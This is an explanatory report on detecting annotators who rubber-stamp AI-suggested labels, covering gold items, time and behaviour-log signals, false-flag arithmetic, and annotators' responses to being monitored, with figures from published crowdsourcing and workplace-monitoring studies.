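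Lowering the cut-off helps only partly. If the team flags only those who catch none of the ten hard errors, it flags 2% of typical annotators but just 60% of rubber-stampers. If it used 30 hard errors and flagged those who caught four or fewer, it would flag about 2% of typical annotators and 98% of rubber-stampers. Hard errors can therefore work, but the test needs three times as many.

Mixing easy and hard errors in one score doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose five of the ten errors are swapped digits, which 82% of crowdworkers caught in the same experiment, and catching the other five requires applying the rules. A typical annotator would still have a 19% chance of catching four or fewer of the ten.

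A low score on gold items may mean that the instructions are poor or the items are hard. To separate these causes from inattention, the team can sort the items by difficulty and score each level separately. The easiest level should contain errors that anyone who reads the item will see, such as a figure that doesn't appear in the table or a label that belongs to a different message. The hardest should contain errors that reviewers can catch only by applying the rules.

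| Easy errors caught | Rule-based errors caught | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Reads the items and knows the rules |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Reads the items but hasn't understood a rule |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Reads some items and skips others |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Accepts without reading |

Only missed easy errors are good evidence of rubber-stamping. The second annotator in the table caught just two rule-based errors and could easily be mistaken for the fourth if judged on that type of error alone.

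If nearly everyone misses the rule-based errors, the problem is probably the instructions, or the items are too hard for this workforce. If only one annotator misses them, that person probably needs the rule explained. Comparing the scores with those of annotators who work without suggestions, as Jain and colleagues do, shows whether the suggestions are causing the misses.

### Showing annotators the right answers

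Gold items normally look like ordinary ones, and annotators aren't told whether they answered them correctly. With visible gold, annotators see the right answer as soon as they submit their own, so the item serves as training as well as a test. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues reported an experiment with this method at Amazon in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021).

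Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform were asked to draw a box around every face in a photograph, and could do as many photographs as they liked. Each of the 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces, and the researchers left out cartoons and statues so that every image had a definite answer. The accuracy score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered. A missed face scored zero.

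After a gold image, workers saw the correct boxes beside their own, the number of faces they had missed, and their accuracy. The researchers also warned them that poor results could bar them from future tasks. The researchers tried several schedules for the gold images. In an improved version, they added bonuses, a banner with the worker's running accuracy, and an immediate second gold image for anyone who failed one. They blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average.

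| Condition | Mean accuracy (out of 100) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 | 183 seconds |
| Gold at the start only | 75.5 | 166 seconds |
| One image in five is gold | 75.5 | 168 seconds |
| Frequent gold at first, then less | 75.7 | 177 seconds |
| Improved version | 79.3 | 168 seconds |

The basic versions gained about two points, and the improved version gained almost six. Replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference. Other common remedies, including higher pay for images with more faces, did no better than the condition without gold.

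Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers leaving, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Many workers in the visible-gold conditions left after a few images, and Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the checks put certain workers off. The comparison group also had only 24 workers, so a few very good or bad ones could have moved its score.

More importantly for rubber-stamping, the workers in these conditions drew their boxes without suggestions, so the experiment shows that feedback can improve drawing accuracy, but not that it makes people catch more wrong suggestions. In the condition closest to reviewing suggestions, workers saw boxes that earlier workers had drawn and could add to them, adjust them or mark the image as complete. Accuracy in this condition was 55.6, the lowest in the study. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that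 some workers may have mistaken the task for a verification job and marked images as complete too early.

A team could try visible gold on wrong suggestions by telling annotators, each time they accept one, that it was wrong and why. It would have to compare missed-error rates with and without this feedback on a separate set of hidden items, because annotators can remember answers they have seen. Revealing too many errors could also teach annotators to reject suggestions by default, so the feedback should cover correct suggestions as well.

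### Placement, rotation and cost

A test at the start of a project measures people when they are most attentive. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. In the Amazon study, workers' accuracy declined over the course of the task if they received gold items only at the start, but remained steady if gold items continued throughout. The schedule that began with frequent gold items placed them at Fibonacci positions (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) up to the fiftieth image, and then at one image in 20. Over 100 images, 11% were gold, compared with 20% for the one-in-five schedule.

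That pattern makes sense for annotation too, since a team knows least about newcomers. Once gold items come at a regular interval, their exact positions should vary at random, or annotators will learn to read only every twentieth item carefully. The team should also spread gold items across the day, since care can lapse during a shift. If one item in 20 is gold and half of the gold items carry wrong suggestions, an annotator will have seen ten of these wrong suggestions after about 400 items. The team has to leave gold items out of the acceptance rate, because the extra wrong suggestions would lower it for anyone who catches them.

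*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against using a few gold questions in a large batch, because workers can identify them collectively. Suppose adjudication confirms 45 of the 60 errors and 200 annotators each see ten a month. Each item then appears about 44 times a month, and every annotator has seen the whole set within five months. The team can retire each item after a fixed number of showings and replace it with an error from the next blind sample. This also keeps the set up to date, since an updated model may make different mistakes.

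With two blind labels per item, finding one new wrong suggestion takes about 13 labels if the model is 85% accurate and 100 if it is 98% accurate, before any expert review. If one item in 20 is hidden gold, about 5% of the annotators' work yields no new labels.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how to balance this cost against the benefit for numerical estimates, such as prices. They assume that each worker has a constant bias, which the gold items (or control items, as they call them) let the team subtract. If a worker answers L items in total and k of them are gold, the mean squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

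(1 + 1/k) ÷ (L − k)

Using more gold items (a larger k) improves the correction for bias but leaves fewer of an annotator's L answers for the real work. The best k is roughly the square root of L, or about 10 gold items in 100 and 20 in 400. This rule is for numerical estimates and doesn't carry over to detecting rubber-stamping, where annotators accept or reject suggestions, though practitioners often treat it as general. The number of gold items needed to tell a careful annotator from a careless one depends on their catch rates, not on how much work they do.

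Liu and colleagues also analyse a method that needs fewer gold items because it uses workers' answers to ordinary items as well. It would be risky here because it assumes that workers' random errors are independent, and annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion all make the same error.

### Preference tasks

Gold items need answers that the team can mark. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes that gold items may not suit open-ended work such as writing, which may need manual checks afterwards. Reviewing a suggested text is easier to test. If a suggested summary gives the wrong year, the team only has to check whether the year is still wrong in the annotator's submission.

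When a rater chooses between two chatbot responses, only clear-cut comparisons can serve as gold items. One response might answer the question correctly while the other gets a simple sum wrong or is in the wrong language. The screen suggests the bad response, which appears on the left in half of the items and on the right in the rest. If both responses are decent and differ in tone, a rater who accepts the suggestion hasn't made an error, even if experts prefer the other response.

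Agreement among a few raters doesn't prove that a comparison is clear-cut. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing the same response, all five will choose it 17% of the time. The team should also ask the raters for their reasons and keep the pair only if they identify the same definite defect.

A good model will probably make few wrong suggestions on clear-cut pairs, so the team may have to create some by damaging a sound response. Putting a false claim in the last paragraph tests whether raters read to the end, whereas they could catch one in the first line at a glance. Raters who pass such items have shown that they read the responses, but the suggestions may still anchor their judgment on close pairs.

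Researchers who collect subjective ratings also need to identify unreliable raters. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022), a study of how people rate the quality of video calls, first collected ratings for 90 videos in a pilot. It then mixed five of them, chosen for their widely different scores, into the first half of each session to identify such raters. It also repeated five videos in the second half.

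Repetition has a further use with suggestions, because it works even on pairs with no right answer. The team can show a rater the same pair on two occasions, some weeks apart, and suggest a different response each time. Accepting both suggestions means choosing opposite winners. Suppose the suggestion has no influence and the rater picks the first response with probability q on each occasion. The chance of accepting both suggestions is then

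q × (1 − q)

which is never more than 25%, even when the rater finds the two responses equally good. It is 21% for a 70% preference, and lower still if the rater remembers the earlier choice. Someone who accepts both suggestions on 15 of 20 repeated pairs is clearly following the suggestions. This could be rubber-stamping or anchoring, and the dwell times on those pairs can help to tell which.

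## How well the three signals identify rubber-stamping

A good signal picks out most of the people who rubber-stamp and few who don't. Not many studies have measured this for work with machine suggestions. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest, because it recorded annotation times and known errors for many annotators.

### Catch rates and times in the emissions experiment

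The 2,784 crowdworkers each checked ten tables. The researchers had expert labels to compare the answers with, and they varied three things at random:

- whether the suggestions on the first three tables were all right or all wrong
- whether annotators who rejected a suggestion had to type in the right figure
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of 75 pence

The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. An annotator who accepted everything would score 43%, and one who rejected everything would score 57%. The average was 68% for people who had to type corrections and 66% for the rest. Those who had to type accepted more wrong suggestions but overcorrected less, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A team that looks only at accuracy would not notice the extra missed errors. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful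 difference. The journal version (Beck et al., *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026) reports the same sample size and main findings.

How often annotators caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| The figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
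| The figure broke the annotation rules | 31% |

Someone who accepts everything misses even the confused digits, so at most 18% of the annotators can have worked that way, and probably far fewer did. Beck and colleagues point out that accuracy varied a lot between tables, which suggests that people were responding to the tables' contents. Excluding annotators who gave the same answer on all ten tables did not change the core findings.

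Annotators' times seemed unrelated to quality in simple comparisons, but not in a regression. The correlation between an annotator's total time and accuracy was below 0.04. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong suggestion and 55 on tables with a right one, and they averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues then sorted the annotators into four groups by total time and ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions. In that analysis, the slower groups missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but they also overcorrected more.

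These results are compatible, partly because the experiment was so large. With 2,784 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so even a correlation of 0.04 could be statistically significant while explaining less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. The slower annotators' overcorrections also offset some of the accuracy they gained by catching errors. Finally, one very long time, such as that of someone who goes to lunch with a table open, can distort a correlation, but that person counts as just one more slow annotator when the researchers sort people into four groups.

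The averages may also be identical, at 55 seconds, because they mix differences between people with differences between tables. In the invented example below, each of the four combinations has the same number of answers.

| | Easy tables | Hard tables |
|---|---|---|
| Faster annotators | 40 seconds, 80% right | 45 seconds, 30% right |
| Slower annotators | 60 seconds, 90% right | 65 seconds, 40% right |

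The slower annotators do better on both easy and hard tables. But hard tables take longer and produce more wrong answers, so right answers take 52 seconds on average and wrong ones 53. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Apart from two tables that nearly everyone found difficult, annotators tended to spend slightly longer on the tables they got wrong more often.

The near-zero correlation is only weak evidence against a time threshold. It describes people working at ordinary speeds, most of whom were probably reading, so it is of little use for judging someone who accepts a table after three seconds. But the regression doesn't justify a high threshold. The fastest quarter contained about 700 people, and their somewhat higher missed-error rate doesn't identify which of them were careless.

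Conscientious people also work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The quickest annotator's median time was 108 seconds per pair and the slowest's was 418. A threshold at half the slowest annotator's median would flag the quickest one on most pairs. Even the generous floor of 600 words a minute, or about 100 seconds for two such stories, is only about 8 seconds below the quickest annotator's median. Someone who skims every pair also keeps a steady pace, so the steady pace that the paper cites as a sign that nobody was rushing doesn't rule out skimming.

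### Predicting quality from behaviour logs

Scrolling, clicks and pauses might reveal more than the total time. Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested this on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform in *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011). Their script logged every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and change of window, with the time in milliseconds, as well as pauses of more than 200 milliseconds. They trained models to predict the quality of a submission from its log alone.

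| Task | Logged submissions | What the model predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | Whether the worker got at least 80% right | 83.2% of predictions right, kappa 0.608 |
| Writing tags for four images | 114 | Whether the worker had clearly cheated | 93.0% right, kappa 0.655 |
| Reading a passage and answering questions | 63 | How many answers were right | Correlation of 0.26 |

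Kappa corrects for the predictions that would be right by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the noun task, chance accuracy would have been about 57%, so the model's accuracy of 83.2% gives a score of (0.832 − 0.571) ÷ (1 − 0.571) = 0.608. The correction matters even more for the tags, because only 17 of the 114 submissions were clear cheats, and a model that labelled every submission honest would have been right 85% of the time.

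The noun result somewhat overstates how well the method works. Most of the words were not nouns, so a worker who left the form blank would score 73% on average and needed only about three correct ticks to pass. The number of boxes a worker clicked was therefore almost enough to predict whether they passed. Without the clicks, the model relied on scrolling, mouse movement and the gap between the platform's time and the logged time (21 seconds on average), and its accuracy fell to 78.3%. In the reading task, a larger gap went with slightly more errors, though this could have been chance. People who leave a task open while doing something else may be a little less careful.

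The 185 submissions also came from only 21 people. The researchers tested the model on new submissions from the same people, so it may partly have learned to recognise individuals. When they gave a similar model each worker's identity, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

The reading task is the most like checking a long document, and the log explained only about 7% of the variation in scores on it. Reading leaves few traces in a log, which records a pause whether someone is concentrating on a paragraph or looking out of the window.

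Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues used a harder test in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018). They logged the behaviour of 106 crowdworkers as they made 3,984 judgements about whether a web page was relevant to a search. The models had to predict whether each judgement matched an expert's. In one version, the models were tested only on workers who were not in the training data.

The best model that used only behaviour predicted whether a judgement was correct 68.8% of the time on these new people. Predicting that every judgement was correct would have achieved 65.6%, so the logs added about three points. A decision tree similar to the one from 2011 achieved 60.4%, which is worse than ignoring the logs. These results are weaker partly because a single judgement is harder to predict than a score on 40 words, since a careful person can easily misjudge one page.

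A signal this weak can still improve a dataset. Goyal and colleagues gave less weight to judgements that seemed wrong based on the log, and the combined labels were 72.0% accurate, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. The 72.0% was the best result among several settings they tried, so a new dataset might show a smaller gain. Reducing the weight of a doubtful label doesn't harm the person who made it, so a team can do it on evidence far too weak to support an accusation.

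Copying a displayed answer is closer to rubber-stamping. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (Matsui, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) studied 547 paid forecasters who estimated the probabilities of political events. A chart showed them the average of other people's forecasts. The researchers grouped the forecasters by the order and timing of their actions, then compared how often each group submitted the exact figures on the chart.

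One group of 104 people copied the average in 3.6% of their forecasts, compared with between 2.5% and 2.8% in the other groups. The difference was statistically significant, but it can't be used to identify individuals because people varied more within each group than between groups. The action sequence that most distinguished the "copying" group was viewing news articles, waiting between a minute and an hour, and then making a forecast, which doesn't look lazy. Forecasting accuracy did not clearly differ between this group and the others. Copying a good average does not reduce accuracy, and neither does accepting a correct suggestion without reading it.

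All three studies look for low effort in tasks where workers weren't reviewing a model's suggested labels, so their detection models may not transfer to that kind of review at all. A lazy worker who has to tick nouns or write tags leaves few actions in the log, but so does a careful annotator who reads a short item, agrees with the suggestion and presses "accept" once. A detection model trained on ordinary labelling could easily mistake the careful annotator for a lazy one.

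### Logs from work with suggestions

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) kept detailed logs as 18 university-affiliated volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested segments on screen. The suggestions cut the average time from 190 seconds to 146.

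According to the log, annotators left 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, split or merged 57%, and deleted none. One segment could undergo several of these changes. This is good evidence that the group as a whole was not rubber-stamping. It doesn't rule out anchoring, as Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge, because people may adjust a suggested segment when they would have drawn a quite different one themselves. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other more when they saw suggestions, but their agreement with the overall human consensus barely changed.

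Some annotators had legitimate reasons to work fast: in the 2025 version of *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, they reported several "perfect" suggestions that they only had to review and submit. A careful annotator and a rubber-stamper would leave the same edit history for these suggestions, and only the time spent and perhaps the playback record could distinguish the two.

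The study did not test whether individual rubber-stampers could be identified, and its 18 volunteers may not have included any. Beck and colleagues had far more people and known errors, but they related time to performance across the whole group and did not test a rule for flagging individuals. Neither study measured what share of rubber-stampers a given threshold would catch or how many careful annotators it would flag by mistake, so a team has to measure both on its own project.

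### Why many flags are false

Suppose a team has 200 annotators and 20 of them rubber-stamp. A signal flags 70% of the rubber-stampers and 10% of everyone else. That produces 14 true flags and 18 false ones, so only 44% of the people flagged are rubber-stamping. False flags outnumber true ones because the 10% error rate applies to 180 people.

The general formula is

share of flags that are true = b·s ÷ (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

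where b is the share of annotators who rubber-stamp, s is the share of those whom the signal catches, and f is the share of careful annotators it flags by mistake. The result depends heavily on b, which the team doesn't know in advance. The last column below assumes a second signal with the same error rates, independent of the first, and a rule that flags only people who trigger both.

| Rubber-stampers among 200 | True and false flags from one signal | Share true with one signal | Share true with two signals |
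|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 and 20 | 13% | 50% |
| 20 | 14 and 18 | 44% | 84% |
| 80 | 56 and 12 | 82% | 97% |

The same signal is therefore far more likely to indicate rubber-stamping on a project where rubber-stamping is common. A team that tests its detection rule on a careless workforce will overestimate how well the rule works on a careful one.

Requiring both signals misses about half the rubber-stampers. If there are 20, the combined rule flags about ten of them and two careful annotators. Flagging anyone who triggers either signal would catch 18, but would also wrongly flag 34 careful annotators. A stricter threshold on a single signal can work nearly as well as adding a second signal. If the team could cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% and still catch 14 rubber-stampers, about 80% of its flags would be correct. However, a stricter threshold usually catches fewer rubber-stampers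 too.

Beck and colleagues' catch rates show how well a single gold item identifies rubber-stampers. Suppose again that 10% of annotators rubber-stamp, that rubber-stampers miss 95% of errors of any kind, and that everyone else misses errors as often as the crowdworkers in the experiment did.

| Error the annotator missed | Share of other annotators who miss it | Chance that the annotator rubber-stamps |
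|---|---|---|
| Confused digits | 18% | 37% |
| Wrong year or category | 23% | 31% |
| Broken annotation rule | 69% | 13% |

Before the test, the chance that a reviewer was rubber-stamping was 10%. Missing a rule-based error would barely change that chance, because most people miss those errors. Missing two pairs of confused digits would raise it to about 76% if the two misses were independent.

The ten-item gold test performs much better, and in theory gold items are the strongest of the three signals. But the test's very low false-flag rate assumes that every careful annotator catches 80% of the errors. Catch rates vary in practice, and a careful annotator who catches only 60% has a 17% chance of failing.

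### Why the signals are not independent

The 84% figure assumes that a careful annotator who triggers one signal by mistake is no more likely than other careful annotators to trigger the other signal. It also assumes that a rubber-stamper who escapes one signal is no more likely than other rubber-stampers to escape the other.

Acceptance rate and time per item are rarely independent signals, because accepting a suggestion usually takes less time than correcting it. Suppose annotators need 20 seconds to read an item and accept the suggestion, and 50 seconds to read it and type a correction. Someone who accepts 85% of suggestions averages 24.5 seconds per item, and someone who accepts 97% averages 20.9, although both read equally carefully. A team that treats the lower average as new evidence is partly counting the acceptance rate twice. An annotator who gets mostly short, easy messages will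 also work fast and accept many suggestions, even when reading carefully.

An annotator who has misunderstood a rule can have a high acceptance rate and poor gold results without rubber-stamping, because they will accept ordinary suggestions that break the rule and fail the gold items that test it.

Signals can also move together over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches and counted how many times in a row each one gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two. For two of the annotators, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch onwards, just as agreement between annotators fell most steeply. The paper interprets the long runs as a sign that people were working on autopilot, which may be right,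 but runs would also have lengthened if more items in the later batches called for the same label. Kappa, which the paper uses to measure agreement, also tends to fall when one label dominates. A change in the material could therefore have produced both the longer runs and the lower agreement even if the annotators were paying attention.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between the signals within each group. If each signal flags a share f of careful annotators, and φ is the correlation between the two flags, then both signals flag

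f² + φ·f·(1 − f)

of them. The same formula works for rubber-stampers, with s in place of f. For the team of 200, assuming the same correlation in both groups:

| Correlation between the signals | True flags | False flags | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 55% |
| 1 | 14 | 18 | 44% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two signals nearly triples the number of careful people who trigger both, compared with no correlation. At a correlation of 1, the second signal adds no information.

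Adjusting for the type of item and comparing acceptances only with other acceptances removes some of the overlap between acceptance rate and time per item. Measuring the two signals on different items also helps, because a single batch of easy messages then can't trigger both.

A pair of signals identifies rubber-stamping best when the two have different innocent explanations, as very short times and missed easy errors do. A quick reader may fall below the time threshold but should still notice a figure that isn't in the table. Someone who finds the rules confusing may miss errors but has no reason to answer in three seconds. A high acceptance rate and missed rule-based errors are a poor pair because confusion about the rules explains both.

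### Testing a combined rule on held-out blind labels

To find out how well a combined rule works, a team has to compare its flags with evidence that wasn't used to make them. Blind labels for ordinary items can provide that evidence. The team collects these labels for a random sample of an annotator's past work and counts how many of the wrong suggestions the annotator accepted. The labellers should not see the annotator's answers or know whom the rule has flagged.

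If 85% of suggestions are right, a sample of 100 contains about 15 wrong ones. A careful annotator who misses 20% of errors would accept about three of them, and a rubber-stamper would accept nearly all, so 100 items per person is usually enough to tell the two apart. If several annotators reviewed the same items, one set of blind labels is enough to check all of them, which greatly reduces the labeling work.

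Blind labels show that someone missed errors, but not why. As with gold items, the team should therefore count a flag as true only if the person missed easy errors, not just ones that depend on a difficult rule.

The team should choose its thresholds using one set of annotators and test them on another. If it split the items instead, the same people would be in both sets, and the thresholds could look accurate just because they fit those people's habits. The 2011 study has this weakness, and Goyal and colleagues also tested their models on new workers to avoid it. A team with only 200 annotators can use ten-fold cross-validation, as both studies did. The team divides the annotators into ten groups, sets the thresholds using nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once.

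A simple rule, with two or three thresholds that the team can justify beforehand, is also safer. With 20 rubber-stampers to learn from, a team that tries dozens of combinations of thresholds will probably find one that works very well by luck. Goyal and colleagues tried a neural network on their nearly 4,000 judgements, and it performed worse than the simpler models, probably because there was too little data.

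To learn how many rubber-stampers the rule missed, the team also needs to check annotators it did not flag. Suppose the rule flags 12 of 200 annotators, and blind labels confirm that ten of them rubber-stamped. That is 83% of those flagged, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 95%. The team then checks 40 of the other 188 at random and finds two more rubber-stampers, which suggests that the rule missed about nine in all. The interval for that estimate is about 3 to 31, so the rule may be catching most rubber-stampers or only a quarter of them. Repeating the check in later rounds, with different annotators each time, narrows both intervals if the model and the mix of items stay much the same.

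## How annotators change when they know they are monitored

A team can test its signals on old logs, but new logs may look different once annotators know what the team measures. Some annotators will read more carefully, some will change only what the team measures, and some will leave. Any of these can make the team's figures look better.

Suppose 100 annotators do equal amounts of work. Seventy are careful and miss 20% of wrong suggestions. The other 30 rubber-stamp and miss 95%, so the team misses 42.5% overall. The team then announces that it records times and uses gold items. The table shows what happens if all 30 rubber-stampers respond in the same way and the careful annotators don't change.

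| Response of the 30 rubber-stampers | Average time per item | Missed-error rate on ordinary items |
|---|---|---|
| They start reading carefully | Rises | 20% |
| They keep items open longer without reading more | Rises | 42.5% |
| They leave | Rises | 20% |

The average time rises in every case, so it is weak evidence of how carefully annotators work. The missed-error rate falls to 20% whether the 30 improve or leave. To find out which happened, the team has to compare each annotator's missed-error rate before and after the announcement, and look up the earlier rates of those who left. The team should use blind labels for ordinary items, because annotators may become more careful only on items they think are gold.

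### Changing only what the team measures

An annotator who knows that time per item is monitored may start keeping each item open for half a minute before accepting it, instead of four seconds, without reading any more of it. They no longer fall below the time threshold, but they miss as many errors as before. The team can still check whether their times rise with the length of the item. If an annotator's typical times on items of 50, 150 and 300 words go from 4, 4 and 5 seconds to 31, 30 and 32, they probably aren't spending the extra time reading. Times of 15, 35 and 65 seconds would suggest that they are.

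If the team has announced a time threshold, it can also check whether times bunch just above that threshold. If the threshold is 10 seconds and the share of an annotator's times between 10 and 12 seconds rises from 4% to 40%, the annotator is probably responding to the threshold, although a batch of similar items could also produce similar times.

Annotators who know that a high acceptance rate attracts attention may reject some suggestions just to lower theirs. Suppose 85% of suggestions are right and an annotator who accepted 990 out of 1,000 now accepts 900. From the acceptance rate, the team can now infer only that the annotator missed at least 33% of the wrong suggestions, down from at least 93%. But if the rejections are unrelated to whether the suggestions are right, about 85 of the 100 rejected suggestions were right, and the annotator still misses 90% of the wrong ones. The monitoring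 has then made the data worse, because on a task with two possible answers the number of correct labels falls from about 843 to 780.

Blind labels for the rejected items would reveal this. In a sample of 20 rejected suggestions, about three would be wrong, compared with about 16 for a careful annotator. Some people may also reject more suggestions because the announcement made them nervous. If they are reading the items, they will still reject wrong suggestions much more often than right ones.

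An annotator who takes care only over items they suspect are gold will get a good gold score while still missing errors in ordinary items. Suppose someone catches nine of ten gold errors, but blind labels for 200 of their ordinary items reveal 30 wrong suggestions, of which they caught six. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 90% and 20%. A smaller gap would be normal, because gold items overrepresent errors that people can see, so the team should compare errors of similar difficulty and check the gap for other annotators. It can also check whether the annotator spends longer on gold items than on ordinary ones of the same type and length. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini found that workers who pooled information could recognise gold questions, and that they spent longer on these without neglecting the rest.

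Unusual behaviour doesn't always mean bad labels. Many of the workers whom Rzeszotarski and Kittur told to cheat still produced acceptable work, so the team should look at the errors in ordinary work before drawing conclusions.

### Accuracy and dropout among long-term crowdworkers

If people do only as much as they must, they should work more carefully when the standard is higher. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform.

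They began with records of work that had lasted between three and nine months. Workers had described parts of images, written questions and answers about images, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy barely changed from the start to the end of their work, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, and 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The checkers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, which is another reason not to treat a gradual fall in times as a sign of carelessness.

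The researchers estimated that about 7% of the people describing images drifted into writing much the same generic phrases for almost every picture. These workers still scored well on accuracy because the phrases were true.

The researchers recruited 1,134 workers to judge whether a phrase such as "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of an image. Each batch had 58 phrases, including three easy ones with known answers. One of these was "a very tall sailboat", shown with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 known-answer phrases that they had judged correctly. If the rating fell below a set standard, the researchers rejected the batch unless the worker had judged all three of its known-answer phrases correctly.

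The researchers randomly set the standard at 96% or 70%. They also randomly chose whether workers could see their rating and the standard, or learned only whether each batch had passed.

| Standard | Could workers see it? | Workers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Yes | 267 | 95.2% |
| 96% | No | 267 | 94.2% |
| 70% | Yes | 300 | 93.6% |
| 70% | No | 300 | 93.3% |

Neither the standard nor its visibility had a significant effect on accuracy. Workers who knew that 70% was enough still averaged almost 94%. But how long they stayed did change. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% standard, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Almost everyone who could see the 70% standard kept working even after falling below it.

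The visible 96% standard therefore seems to have worked by selecting workers rather than improving them. The group that saw the standard averaged about one point higher than the group with the hidden 96% standard, which could be due to weaker workers leaving or to chance. A team that announces a strict standard should expect some people to leave and should not assume that the rest will catch more errors.

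The people who left were not necessarily bad at the job. On 30 items with known answers, a 96% standard allows only one mistake. In a pilot with 100 other workers, the median accuracy was 95.5%, and someone with that accuracy will make two or more mistakes in 30 about 39% of the time. The standard must have discouraged many ordinary workers who were unlucky.

If workers are this consistent, a team can judge their accuracy early. In the data on writing questions, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when assuming that everyone was average. The data covers only people who completed at least 200 tasks, so it doesn't show how well five tasks would predict the accuracy of someone who soon leaves. Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters could reduce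 checks on workers who have proved reliable. However, in the Amazon experiment with visible gold, accuracy declined when workers saw gold items only at the start, which is a reason for caution.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to rubber-stamping. All 1,134 workers knew that the researchers were accepting or rejecting their work, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing the standard, not of knowing they were monitored. They were also already getting about 94% of easy items right, which left little room for improvement. A rubber-stamper who misses 95% of errors could improve far more just by reading the items. Judging someone else's phrase is quite close to reviewing a suggestion, but nobody told the workers that a model had proposed the phrase.

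### Monitoring in other workplaces

Research on employees does compare people with and without monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was −.01, with a 95% interval from −.06 to .03. It was the same for the quality and the quantity of work, analyzed separately.

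The average correlation was near zero, but the true correlations had an estimated standard deviation of .10, so monitoring may go with somewhat better performance in some workplaces and somewhat worse in others. Many of the tasks were also unlike annotation. In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

Monitoring was weakly correlated with more stress (.11), lower job satisfaction (−.10) and more counterproductive behaviour (.09), which includes working less than agreed. A correlation of .09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Most of the studies in real workplaces were not experiments, so the direction of cause is uncertain. For example, employers may monitor more closely where staff already break the rules.

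Feedback from the monitoring system seems to matter:

| Correlation of monitoring with | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −.02 | .05 |
| Stress | −.02 | .27 |
| Job satisfaction | −.10 | −.31 |

The setting, rather than feedback, may explain much of why stress was higher in the samples with feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. Monitoring was generally associated with more stress in workplaces than in laboratories, probably because an employee has more to lose than a student in a short experiment.

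The interval for performance with feedback runs from −.02 to .11, which is compatible with no effect or a small benefit. An earlier meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) covered only monitoring used to give feedback and found that it correlated positively with performance. If monitoring helps at all, it probably does so when people learn something from the results.

The purpose of the monitoring may matter too, although the evidence is mixed. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose. The data that Siegel and colleagues collected show no clear gain with a stated purpose either. The correlation between monitoring and performance was .03 when employees heard no purpose, zero when the stated purpose was to help them develop, and −.04 when it was to maintain performance.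 All three intervals included zero.

### Annotators who pass their work to an AI model

An annotator who asks another model whether to accept a suggestion is not giving an independent human judgement, even if the answer is right. Estimates of how often people on crowdsourcing platforms use AI models vary widely, and many people use them even though they know someone may check.

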